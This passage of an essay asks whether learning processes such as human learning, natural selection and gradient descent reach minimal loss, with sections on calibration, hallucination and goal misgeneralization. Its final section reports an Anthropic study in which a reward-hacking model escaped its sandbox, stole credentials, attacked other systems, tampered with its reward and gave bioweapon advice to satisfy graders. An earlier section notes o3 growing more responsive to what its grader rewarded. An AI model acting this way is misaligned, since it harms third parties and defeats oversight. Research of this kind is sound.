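Random variation wouldn't help, because the neurons vary together and the difference between their rates would never change. A learning rule that tries small variations and keeps the successful ones would therefore estimate a slope of zero in a direction where the true slope is steep. Hennig and colleagues point out that in less extreme cases, correlated variation tilts the estimated gradient away from the steepest direction unless the brain corrects for it.

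These limits aren't permanent. Oby and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys weeks of practice, and the monkeys produced patterns of neural activity that the researchers hadn't seen before learning. A day's performance is therefore a poor guide to the best a brain can learn, just as the loss of a briefly trained language model is a poor guide to the lowest loss its network could reach.

### Learning traps

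People can also settle on a false belief that keeps them from finding the evidence against it. Govoni and colleagues describe a simple case called the "hot stove effect," in which someone who touches a hot stove may avoid all stoves and so never learn that most are cold.

In *The Limits of Learning*, Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis (2018) had participants decide whether to approach or avoid items with several features. Selective attention led many of them to a rule that was too simple. For example, suppose an item is harmful only if it is both striped and large, and the four combinations of pattern and size are equally common. Approaching a harmless item earns 1 point, and approaching a harmful one loses 3. The correct rule earns 0.75 points per item on average. A person who avoids everything striped earns 0.5, never gets hurt, and never finds out that small striped items are safe.

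Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik (2022) gave a task of this kind to children and adults in *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task*. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true rule better, even though they expected losses from exploring. In one of the studies, adults who were shown the kind of evidence children usually collect learned like children, and children who were shown adults' evidence learned like adults. So the adults could learn the true rule, but when they made their own choices, they explored too little to collect the evidence they needed.

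Staying in a trap can be rational. In the example, the correct rule gains only 0.25 points per item, so it takes 12 items to make up for one harmful item. A person who expects to see only a few more items may do best not to experiment. But a person who will face many more items misses out on points by not testing the rule.

### Near-optimal perception

Perception provides some of the best evidence for optimal behavior. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002), in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion*, asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see and feel. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most precise combined estimate weights each sense by 1 divided by its variance:

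weight of vision = (1/variance of vision) / (1/variance of vision + 1/variance of touch)

If vision has a variance of 1 and touch a variance of 4, vision should get a weight of 0.8. When the visual estimate is 56 millimeters and the touch estimate is 54, the best combined estimate is 55.6, with a variance of 0.8. If noise in the image raises vision's variance to 16, its weight should drop to 0.2 and the combined estimate to 54.4.

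Ernst and Banks measured the precision of each sense separately, then used these measurements to predict judgments made with both. The predictions were close at several levels of visual noise, and the researchers didn't have to adjust the theory to fit the combined judgments. This supports the view that people come close to the minimum loss on this task.

In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison warn against generalizing from such successes. They review eight kinds of suboptimal perceptual decisions, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, misplaced confidence and incorrect weighting of the senses. They also object that "optimal" is too flexible, because it depends on what researchers assume about a person's sensory noise, expectations and goals. They recommend building detailed models of how people decide, and testing them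 across many tasks, instead of asking whether behavior is optimal. That advice is sound for prediction, because knowing which mistakes people will make is more useful than knowing whether they make any.

### Counting effort, computation and uncertainty

A common reply to this evidence of suboptimal behavior is that researchers have left out some of the constraints on their subjects. Thinking takes time, muscles use energy, exploration is risky, and subjects don't know the rules of an experiment in advance. Behavior that looks wasteful might be the best available given these constraints.

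This reply is often reasonable, but if people choose the costs after seeing the behavior, they can explain any behavior, just as they could by adding terms to a network's loss. To test the reply, researchers have to measure the costs separately, or change them and predict how behavior will respond. Selinger and colleagues, for example, changed how much energy walking took and predicted a new step rate.

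The earlier example with A and B shows how a similar test could work for melioration. An animal that cares less about later rewards might be right to choose A, since it gains 0.1 immediately and loses 0.025 on each of the next 20 choices. If delaying a reward by one choice reduces its value to the animal to a fixed fraction of what it was, A is the better choice when that fraction is below about 80%. Researchers could measure the fraction in a different task. If it were 95%, impatience wouldn't explain why the animal chooses A.

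Raising the stakes is another way to test whether a person's habit is the best behavior available to them. Suppose the habit loses 5 points an hour, and someone defends it by saying that changing it would take effort worth more than 5 points an hour. If the loss rises to 50 points an hour and the person still doesn't change, the effort must be worth more than 50. That is hard to believe if the person makes equally demanding changes elsewhere for 20 points an hour.

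In de Rugy and colleagues' experiment, people kept using a habitual pattern that took more effort than necessary, so a preference for low effort predicts the opposite of what they did. Anyone arguing that they still chose the best available behavior would have to appeal to the difficulty of learning a new pattern, which nobody measured.

Uncertainty has similar limits as an explanation. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds that received signals of a "jackpot" preferred an option that gave them less food, earning an average of 51.2 rewards compared with 91.5 without the signals. The signals came after the choice, too late to help the birds get food, so saying that the birds value information adds a new goal instead of showing that they pursued food well.

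### Refusing direct reward

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains, and some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Most people wouldn't want to spend their lives this way, even if they believed it would activate their brain's reward system more than anything else could. Alignment researchers sometimes cite this refusal as evidence that a system trained by reward doesn't necessarily pursue reward.

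Reward helps shape what people want, but many people want things like friendship or knowledge and would turn down a larger reward signal to keep them. This supports the possibility that a learner could act like Turner's agent, which avoids the blueberry to protect its interest in raspberries. It also counts against the strict claim that people learn the best available behavior, if "best" means producing the strongest reward signal.

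But most people who refuse the stimulation have never tried it, so their brains have had no chance to reinforce it. Their refusal doesn't show that they would still refuse after trying it, and drug addiction suggests that some wouldn't. The brain's learning also may not maximize the signal. On a standard account, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Learning shrinks that difference by correcting the animal's expectations.

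The refusal is also weak evidence of how common such goals would be in other learners. People have innate drives, live among others who disapprove of addiction, and can rarely access their own reward circuits. An AI system may have none of these protections. By its late checkpoint, o3 had become more responsive to its estimate of what its grader rewarded.

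## Does natural selection maximize fitness?

Natural selection, a process that resembles training, produced the innate drives that lead many people to refuse raw reward. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Biologists often divide this number by the population's average to get relative fitness. If we treat fitness as negative loss, then on the strict reading, evolution should end with the fittest organisms possible.

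### The Price equation

The Price equation appeared earlier in an example about polite answers spreading through a language model's output. That example left out the equation's second term. If z is a trait, w is relative fitness and Δz is the difference between offspring and their parent, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term is the covariance of the trait with fitness. The second, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

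Suppose half the birds in a population have beaks 10 millimeters long and half have beaks 12 millimeters long. The short-beaked birds have a relative fitness of 0.8 and the long-beaked ones 1.2. The covariance between relative fitness and beak length is 0.2, so selection alone would raise the average length from 11 to 11.2. If mutations make every chick's beak 0.05 millimeters shorter than its parent's, the average rises only to 11.15. If they make it 0.2 millimeters shorter, the average stays at 11, even though longer beaks are still an advantage.

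*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) relates this to gradient descent. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, which for the beaks is 1 × 0.2. Gradient descent multiplies a slope by the learning rate, so variation acts as a learning rate, with a separate value for each direction. A population with no variation in some direction can't move that way, however steep the slope.

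Frank stresses that the equation is just a way of dividing up a change. It follows from the definition of an average and would also hold for a population heading for extinction, so it is no evidence that selection reaches a maximum.

### Where the comparison with gradient descent fails

Gradient descent calculates how each parameter affects the loss, but natural selection depends only on how many offspring each organism leaves, which reflects the combined effects of all its genes and a lot of luck. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business in which the only feedback on millions or billions of decisions is whether it goes bankrupt.

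Selection can also act only on mutations that have occurred, and some kinds are more common than others. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter DNA mutations are transitions (swaps between chemically similar letters), compared with 33% if all swaps were equally likely. As a population uses up the beneficial mutations of the common kind, further improvements become harder to find. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) tested this in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* by engineering strains in which transitions made up between 2% and 97% of these mutations.

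A more basic difference is that fitness usually isn't a fixed function of an organism's genes. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* measured five mutations that biologists had considered beneficial under all conditions in one laboratory environment, and found that their effects on fitness depended on how common they were. Selection can then make a whole population worse off. In the earlier melioration example, A and B could be two variants in a population, and their payoffs could be growth rates that fall as A becomes more common. A would then always outgrow B and take over, although this would lower the population's growth rate from 0.5 to 0.1.

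### Lost mutations and the drift barrier

Even when a mutation's advantage is constant, chance can eliminate it. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces this result to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Suppose each carrier of a new mutation leaves a random number of offspring that inherit it, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s, where s is the mutation's advantage. If u is the chance that the mutation survives in the long run, then

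1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u)

For small s, the solution is about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has a 2% chance of surviving in a large population, and one with a 10% advantage has only about a 20% chance. Simulations of a population of 250,000 in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* gave the same result for small advantages.

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version of the 2s rule, in which the chance of fixation is 2s divided by the variance in offspring numbers, so more variable reproduction makes loss more likely. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, show that the chance can be far above 2s if the mutation also makes the population larger, for example because mutants release a substance that helps every member.

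A lost mutation can occur again, and one with a 1% advantage has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it survives. Suppose it occurs once in a billion new gene copies. It will typically become established within about 500 generations in a population that makes 100 million copies per generation, but will need about 5 million generations in one that makes 10,000.

In small populations, chance can also make a harmful variant universal. Biologists call random changes in a variant's frequency genetic drift. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size N, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. N is usually well below the actual number of organisms. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, call the point where drift overwhelms selection the drift barrier. For diploid organisms,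 which carry two copies of each gene, this point is an advantage of about 1/(2N).

The barrier is gradual. Consider a site in the DNA that can have a better or a worse variant. If mutations are rare and sites evolve independently, then in the long run

odds of the better variant = (rate of beneficial mutation / rate of harmful mutation) × e^(4Ns)

The table uses N = 10,000, a common long-term estimate for humans, and a ratio of ten harmful mutations to every beneficial one.

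| Advantage (s) | Compared with 1/(2N) | Share of sites with the better variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 9% |
| 0.00001 | A fifth | 13% |
| 0.00005 | Equal | 42% |
| 0.0001 | Twice | 85% |
| 0.0005 | Ten times | Above 99.99% |

This is the formula for the joint reading, with mutation bias as the bias ratio and 4N as β. It is a standard result for this simple kind of evolution, though it was only an illustration for SGD. The comparative reading fails below the barrier, where the worse variant is more common because mutation keeps producing it.

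Lynch and colleagues estimate that the barrier ranges from about 10⁻⁸ in the smallest eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to 10⁻⁵ in the largest. One useless extra letter of DNA takes about 10⁻⁸ of a bacterium's energy budget, which is just enough for selection to remove it. In a typical multicellular species, a useless insertion has to be more than 10,000 letters long to use enough energy for selection to remove it.

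Lynch and colleagues also compared the fastest growth rates of nearly 1,000 species. Among eukaryotes that feed on other organisms, larger species grow more slowly, but the decline is too gradual to fit the usual physical explanations. They suggest that larger species have smaller effective populations and so accumulate more mutations that slightly slow growth. The fastest bacteria come close to an approximate physical limit, the 20 minutes or so that a ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) would need to make the proteins for another ribosome. This suggests that selection may get very near an optimum when populations are huge and the trait matters a great deal.

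Mutation rates fit the theory too. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so selection should favor accurate copying of DNA, and it should do so more effectively in larger populations. According to *Wanted* (2026), an essay on random variation in cells, the drift barrier is consistent with mutation rates across cellular life, with an r² of about 0.8. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026), it probably doesn't explain the differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less than those of cellular life as a whole.

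### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, which they can later thaw to measure fitness by letting old and new bacteria compete.

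Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would if the bacteria were approaching a maximum. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013) by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. With t as the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness as 1, the curves were

with a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

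without a ceiling: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The second curve fitted better. It also predicted later fitness accurately from the first 20,000 generations, while the first curve predicted too little improvement.

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3%, and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

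These results refute the strict reading for every population that later improved in the same environment. They don't rule out a limit to fitness, which could lie far above the present level. Even on the curve without a ceiling, further progress would be extremely slow, because each doubling of fitness takes about 1,500 times as many generations as had already passed. The shape of the curve also isn't enough to determine why progress slows. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that several models fit it about equally well, including some in which mutations don't affect each other's benefits.

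Every flask also contains citrate, a large potential food source that the ancestor couldn't use under these conditions. By 60,000 generations, only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to grow on it. The other eleven resemble the reinforcement learning agent that never tries the better action.

The experiment has continued well past the last of those competitions. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that researchers froze the generation 82,500 samples in November 2025. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalyzed the older competition data using fitness per generation and fitness per daily growth cycle. Fitness kept rising on both measures, but the populations' rankings differed between them at almost every time point, and the fittest population was not the same. Although the evolved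 bacteria are fitter than their ancestor, *The stagnation paradox* points out that they produce fewer cells when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

### The genetic code

The genetic code is often cited as an example of near-optimality. Cells read DNA in three-letter groups called codons, and the code assigns each of the 64 codons to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal. In the standard code, misreading one letter often gives the same amino acid or a chemically similar one.

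Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the standard genetic code with a million alternatives in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998). They generated the alternatives by keeping the standard code's groups of codons and shuffling which amino acid each group stood for. They scored each code by the average change in an amino acid's affinity for water when one letter was misread, giving more weight to common errors. Only one of the million alternatives had a smaller average change than the standard code.

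This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the code is the best possible. If one in a million of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids is better, then more than 2 trillion better codes exist. Artem Novozhilov, Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin (2007) searched for improvements by swapping amino acid assignments and found that the standard code was only about halfway between a random code and its local optimum. Changing the code now would disrupt thousands of proteins at once, which could explain why evolution stopped there.

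Selection for resisting errors may not be the main reason the genetic code resists them. In *A Neutral Origin for Error Minimization in the Genetic Code* (2008), Steven Massey simulated codes that grew by assigning similar codons to similar amino acids, as might happen when cells duplicate and modify the genes for the molecules that read codons. Many of these codes resisted errors well, although the simulation didn't select for error resistance.

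### The adaptationism debate

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an optimum. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where rounded arches meet under a dome. They are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them.

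Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into traits, inventing a purpose for each, and inventing another when the first one failed. If a trait still looked imperfect, biologists called it the best compromise between competing demands. Biologists rarely considered drift, by-products of growth, or several equally good solutions. For example, Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African ones have two. Horns may well be useful, but we need not suppose that one horn is better in Asia and two are better in Africa.

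Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990) that optimality models don't try to prove that organisms are optimal. A biologist assumes that selection has maximized something, specifies the organism's options and constraints, and works out what it should do. If the prediction fails, the biologist has probably misunderstood the constraints. Parker had used this method to study dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilizes more of a female's eggs but has less time to find other females. The model predicted that males would mate for 41 minutes, and they averaged about 36.

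That is a good defense of the method, and the prediction could have failed badly. But a researcher who responds to every mismatch by revising the constraints can't cite the successes as evidence that selection finds optima, since the method assumes that it does. Drift is also an alternative explanation. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (2025) shows that species under identical selection can have different average traits just because their effective population sizes differ, and notes that studies of how traits vary with body size almost always overlook this.

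### Humans and genetic fitness

Evolution favored people who passed on more of their genes, including through relatives who share them. Yet few people try to spread their genes as much as possible. Many use contraception, and men don't compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks. Turner used this as a counterexample to the inference that selecting an AI for reward produces one that pursues reward. In the exchange with Christiano, Turner added that the inference would be too weak even if selection did happen to produce such an AI.

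Christiano agreed that people don't effectively maximize genetic fitness, but didn't think this pointed to any particular failure of gradient descent. Christiano also observed that people seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and expected further selection to strengthen it.

Turner's point is compatible with even the strict reading, since the fittest possible humans for ancestral conditions might still have wanted food, sex and their children's safety instead of genetic fitness. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow outer process that builds a faster inner learner but plays no part in that learner's decisions. Before effective contraception, wanting sex and caring for the resulting children led to nearly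 the same behavior as wanting descendants, much as seeking red things in the maze led to the same behavior as seeking doors.

Christiano's prediction relies on the weaker, comparative reading, in which higher fitness makes a trait more likely than it would otherwise be. The Price equation can give a rough estimate of how long the change might take. Suppose that people whose desire for descendants is one standard deviation above average have 10% more children. The covariance term is then 0.1 standard deviations per generation. If children inherit only a fifth of their parents' difference from the average, the transmission term is −0.08, leaving a gain of 0.02. At that rate, the average desire would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years, to rise by one standard deviation. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations, so present behavior is weak evidence of where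 selection would lead under modern conditions.

Even with more time, natural selection might not produce people who care about genetic fitness as such. For nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, so a mutation could not easily have made people want to spread their genes. Wanting thriving grandchildren requires only ideas that people already had. Language models differ in that they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which limits the analogy.

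## Which predictions about trained models rest on the assumption

Predictions about trained models often start from the loss, but not all of them assume that training reaches a minimum. Some of the most successful need only a weak version of that assumption, and one of them would be wrong if the strict version were true. Predictions about how a model will behave outside training usually depend on more than the loss.

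### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. A popular explanation for why many networks are calibrated is that expected cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities. That explanation relies on the strict reading of the assumption, but real networks are far from the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation that needs a much weaker assumption.

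Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its answers on a large group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average cross-entropy loss on these questions is 0.778 nats. If it replaced every 80% with 60%, its loss would fall to 0.673 nats. It could make this change without learning anything about any particular question. So if no simple correction of this kind would lower a model's expected loss, the model must be calibrated, however often its answers are wrong.

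Błasiok and colleagues prove an exact version for squared error. They consider corrections that change gradually as the model's prediction changes, and call the most that any of them can lower the loss the post-processing gap. Then

(calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × calibration error

If the model in the example outputs 80% on every question, its calibration error is 0.2. The correction lowers its squared error from 0.28 to 0.24, so the gap is 0.04, which is 0.2².

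This condition resembles the local reading, but it concerns changes to a model's outputs rather than small changes to its parameters. A global minimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. Suppose half of all cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of a positive case is 50%. The S-curve with the lowest possible loss gives about 79% at x = 0.9, because an S-curve can't stay flat in the middle and rise steeply at the sides.

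Deep networks can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues think well-trained networks have probably found any easy improvements of this kind, though they don't prove that SGD finds them. The improvements also have to lower expected loss. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly and were often badly calibrated, because a correction that would have helped on new images would not have lowered the training loss.

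The argument also allows for some inductive bias. If training minimizes squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, and a correction adds at most one unit of complexity, the post-processing gap is at most λ. With λ = 0.01, the calibration error can't exceed 0.1.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the meaning of a language model's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

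A model can correct its confidence in an answer such as "Paris" only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be calibrated after pre-training if they answered directly, but not necessarily if they reasoned first, since models often can't predict which answer their reasoning will lead to. The researchers also had no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective.

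More than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely confirmed this prediction. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On math problems, they became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family of models, supervised training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but a later stage based on comparisons between answers made it much worse.

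Calibration didn't depend much on the size of the pre-trained models. Models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, though their losses must be further from the irreducible loss than those of the largest models. This is good evidence that calibration doesn't come from being near the minimum.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive hallucinations from a similar premise about corrections. Take all the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a number s, and rescale so that everything still sums to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the expected loss is

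model's total probability for those statements − their true share of the text

Suppose we take every passage to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gives these passages 70% in total but they make up 90% of the training text, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is −0.2, so raising s slightly would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this slope δ and expect it to be small after pre-training, because a network only has to adjust one number to remove it.

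A small δ leads to errors when the text contains facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a model has learned that obituaries state birthdays but has never seen a particular person's birthday. To match the text, it has to give some probability to statements of that birthday. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

The general result compares generating statements with judging them. Mix true statements equally with random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it more than the threshold probability. Then

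error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model misclassifies 30% of the statements and δ is 0.02, at least 57% of what it generates will be false.

Kalai and colleagues also relate errors to how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. With δ = 0, their theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million training examples, but only about 8% for a million. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and found no similar statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly or follow a rule, as in arithmetic.

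Taken strictly, the assumption wrongly implies that trained models won't hallucinate. A sufficiently large model at the global minimum of training loss would only repeat its training text, which Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes to be free of errors. A model at the global minimum of expected loss would give the true probabilities, so it wouldn't produce falsehoods either. The models in the theorem hallucinate because they have made the easy corrections without learning all the facts.

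Kalai and colleagues' explanation for why hallucinations survive later training uses the comparative reading instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing with 10% confidence earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, and a guess made with 80% confidence loses one point on average. The tests score finished models, so the explanation also depends on developers training or choosing models with such scores in mind.

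### Which tasks are hard

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the next-word prediction objective to forecast where language models would make mistakes. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer was likely text.

They tested this with tasks where probability shouldn't matter. One was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. It translated into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%.

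A Bayesian example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favors the right word over a wrong one by 9 to 1. If both words are equally likely in that position, the model gives the right one a probability of 90%. If the wrong word is 20 times as likely there, the model gives the right one only 31%. Taking into account how likely each word is makes sense when decoding is imperfect, but a model that could decode perfectly would not need to.

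This forecast therefore also depends on training stopping short of the minimum. It relies on the weaker, comparative version of the assumption, that training is more likely to produce abilities that lower the loss more. Text encoded by shifting each letter 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as text shifted 12 places. If decoding either one lowers the loss by the same amount per message, learning to decode the common shift lowers the average loss over 100 times as much.

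In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning. It did much better on rare tasks than the models tested earlier. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy at decoding shifted messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

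Some of the difference between common and rare tasks also returned when the tasks were harder. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, though it got nearly all of both right. The change supports the general approach, since a new training objective improved performance on the kind of task it rewarded. The numbers are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do much better.

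### The perfect text predictor

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a far more ambitious argument from the same objective. He disputes the idea that a model trained on human text can be at most as intelligent as the people who wrote it, by considering what a perfect predictor would have to be able to do. For example, some web page probably lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of the list can easily choose the primes first and multiply them, but a perfect predictor would have to factor each product, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large enough numbers.

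Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well would require knowing how the experiment turned out. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict at once. Yudkowsky adds that predicting someone's mistakes can take more intelligence than making them, as when an actor plays a less able character.

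This correctly describes the loss. A number determines its factors, so a predictor with unlimited computation would remove that part of the loss. The argument refutes the claim that next-word prediction stops rewarding improvement at the human level. That conclusion doesn't depend on any reading of the minimal-loss assumption, because it concerns which abilities would lower the loss, not which ones training produces.

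The argument needs a further premise before it can be used to predict what any actual model will learn. Suppose one token in a billion depends on factoring large numbers, and a model loses 10 nats on each of them. Learning to factor would lower its average loss by 0.00000001 nats. Chinchilla's loss was 0.156 nats above the irreducible loss by the corrected scaling formula, so other improvements could have lowered its loss far more. Training would also have to find a method of factoring, and the network would need enough computation to run it.

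One critic compared this to playing rock-paper-scissors after seeing the opponent's move in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a trained player that wins a third of its games hasn't learned anything impressive. How hard a task is to do perfectly is a poor guide to how hard it is to do as well as the model does.

Yudkowsky also infers that it would be surprising if such models thought like humans. But a model that has not reached minimum loss may best predict a person's reasoning by copying the steps. It would then reach correct conclusions for the same reasons as the person. How human a model's methods are depends on its architecture and inductive bias as well as its loss. Current models are a poor test of the argument because developers also train them with reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

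### Equal losses, different behavior

Even the strict reading of the assumption doesn't determine which solution a system learns when several have the same training loss but behave differently outside training, like the door-seeker and the red-seeker in the maze.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated what alignment researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

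"Get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward in every training level. As with the gold coins and cupcakes, more varied training can make the rewards differ, and Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they moved the coin in more levels. Suppose the coin is moved in 2% of levels and an agent that runs right always misses it in those levels. Running right then earns 2% less. In the formula for the joint reading, that difference would outweigh a 1,000-to-1 bias toward running right once β exceeded about 345.

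Language models with the same loss can also differ in how well they learn other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models with almost exactly this loss, those that were larger or had trained for longer after their loss stopped falling did better when they later had to learn other tasks. The researchers could also make a model worse at later tasks, without raising its loss, by adding an objective designed to do that.

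These models gave nearly the same probabilities, so they differed in how they represented the text internally. In an extreme case, a model whose internal representation is just a list of the correct probabilities has the lowest possible loss, but its representation was less useful for the later tasks than those of ordinary trained models. Liu and colleagues proved that SGD, once it reaches the lowest loss, is biased toward flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly around the solution. In their experiments, flatter minima correlated with better performance on later tasks. They couldn't test this on ordinary text because they couldn't train models to the lowest loss on it.

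*Nexus* (2026) reports better performance on later tasks at the same pre-training loss. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimizers leave consistent differences in a model's weights and activations, and that a model forgets less in later training if developers keep the pre-training optimizer. The second result is evidence that the choice of optimizer has lasting effects, whether or not the losses are equal.

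### A Claude model that learned to cheat

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model generalizes from rewards for cheating. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus in 80 real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They think this plausibly imitates what might have happened if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent cheating in its ordinary training.

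The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then did much worse things in simulated tests. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in these tests.

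But when there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

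The weakened comparative reading predicts part of this result. Cheating earned reward in the training environments, so training made cheating more common. The reading doesn't predict what happens without a grader, because every training environment had one, and a model that misbehaves everywhere would have earned the same reward there as a model that misbehaves only when there is a grader.

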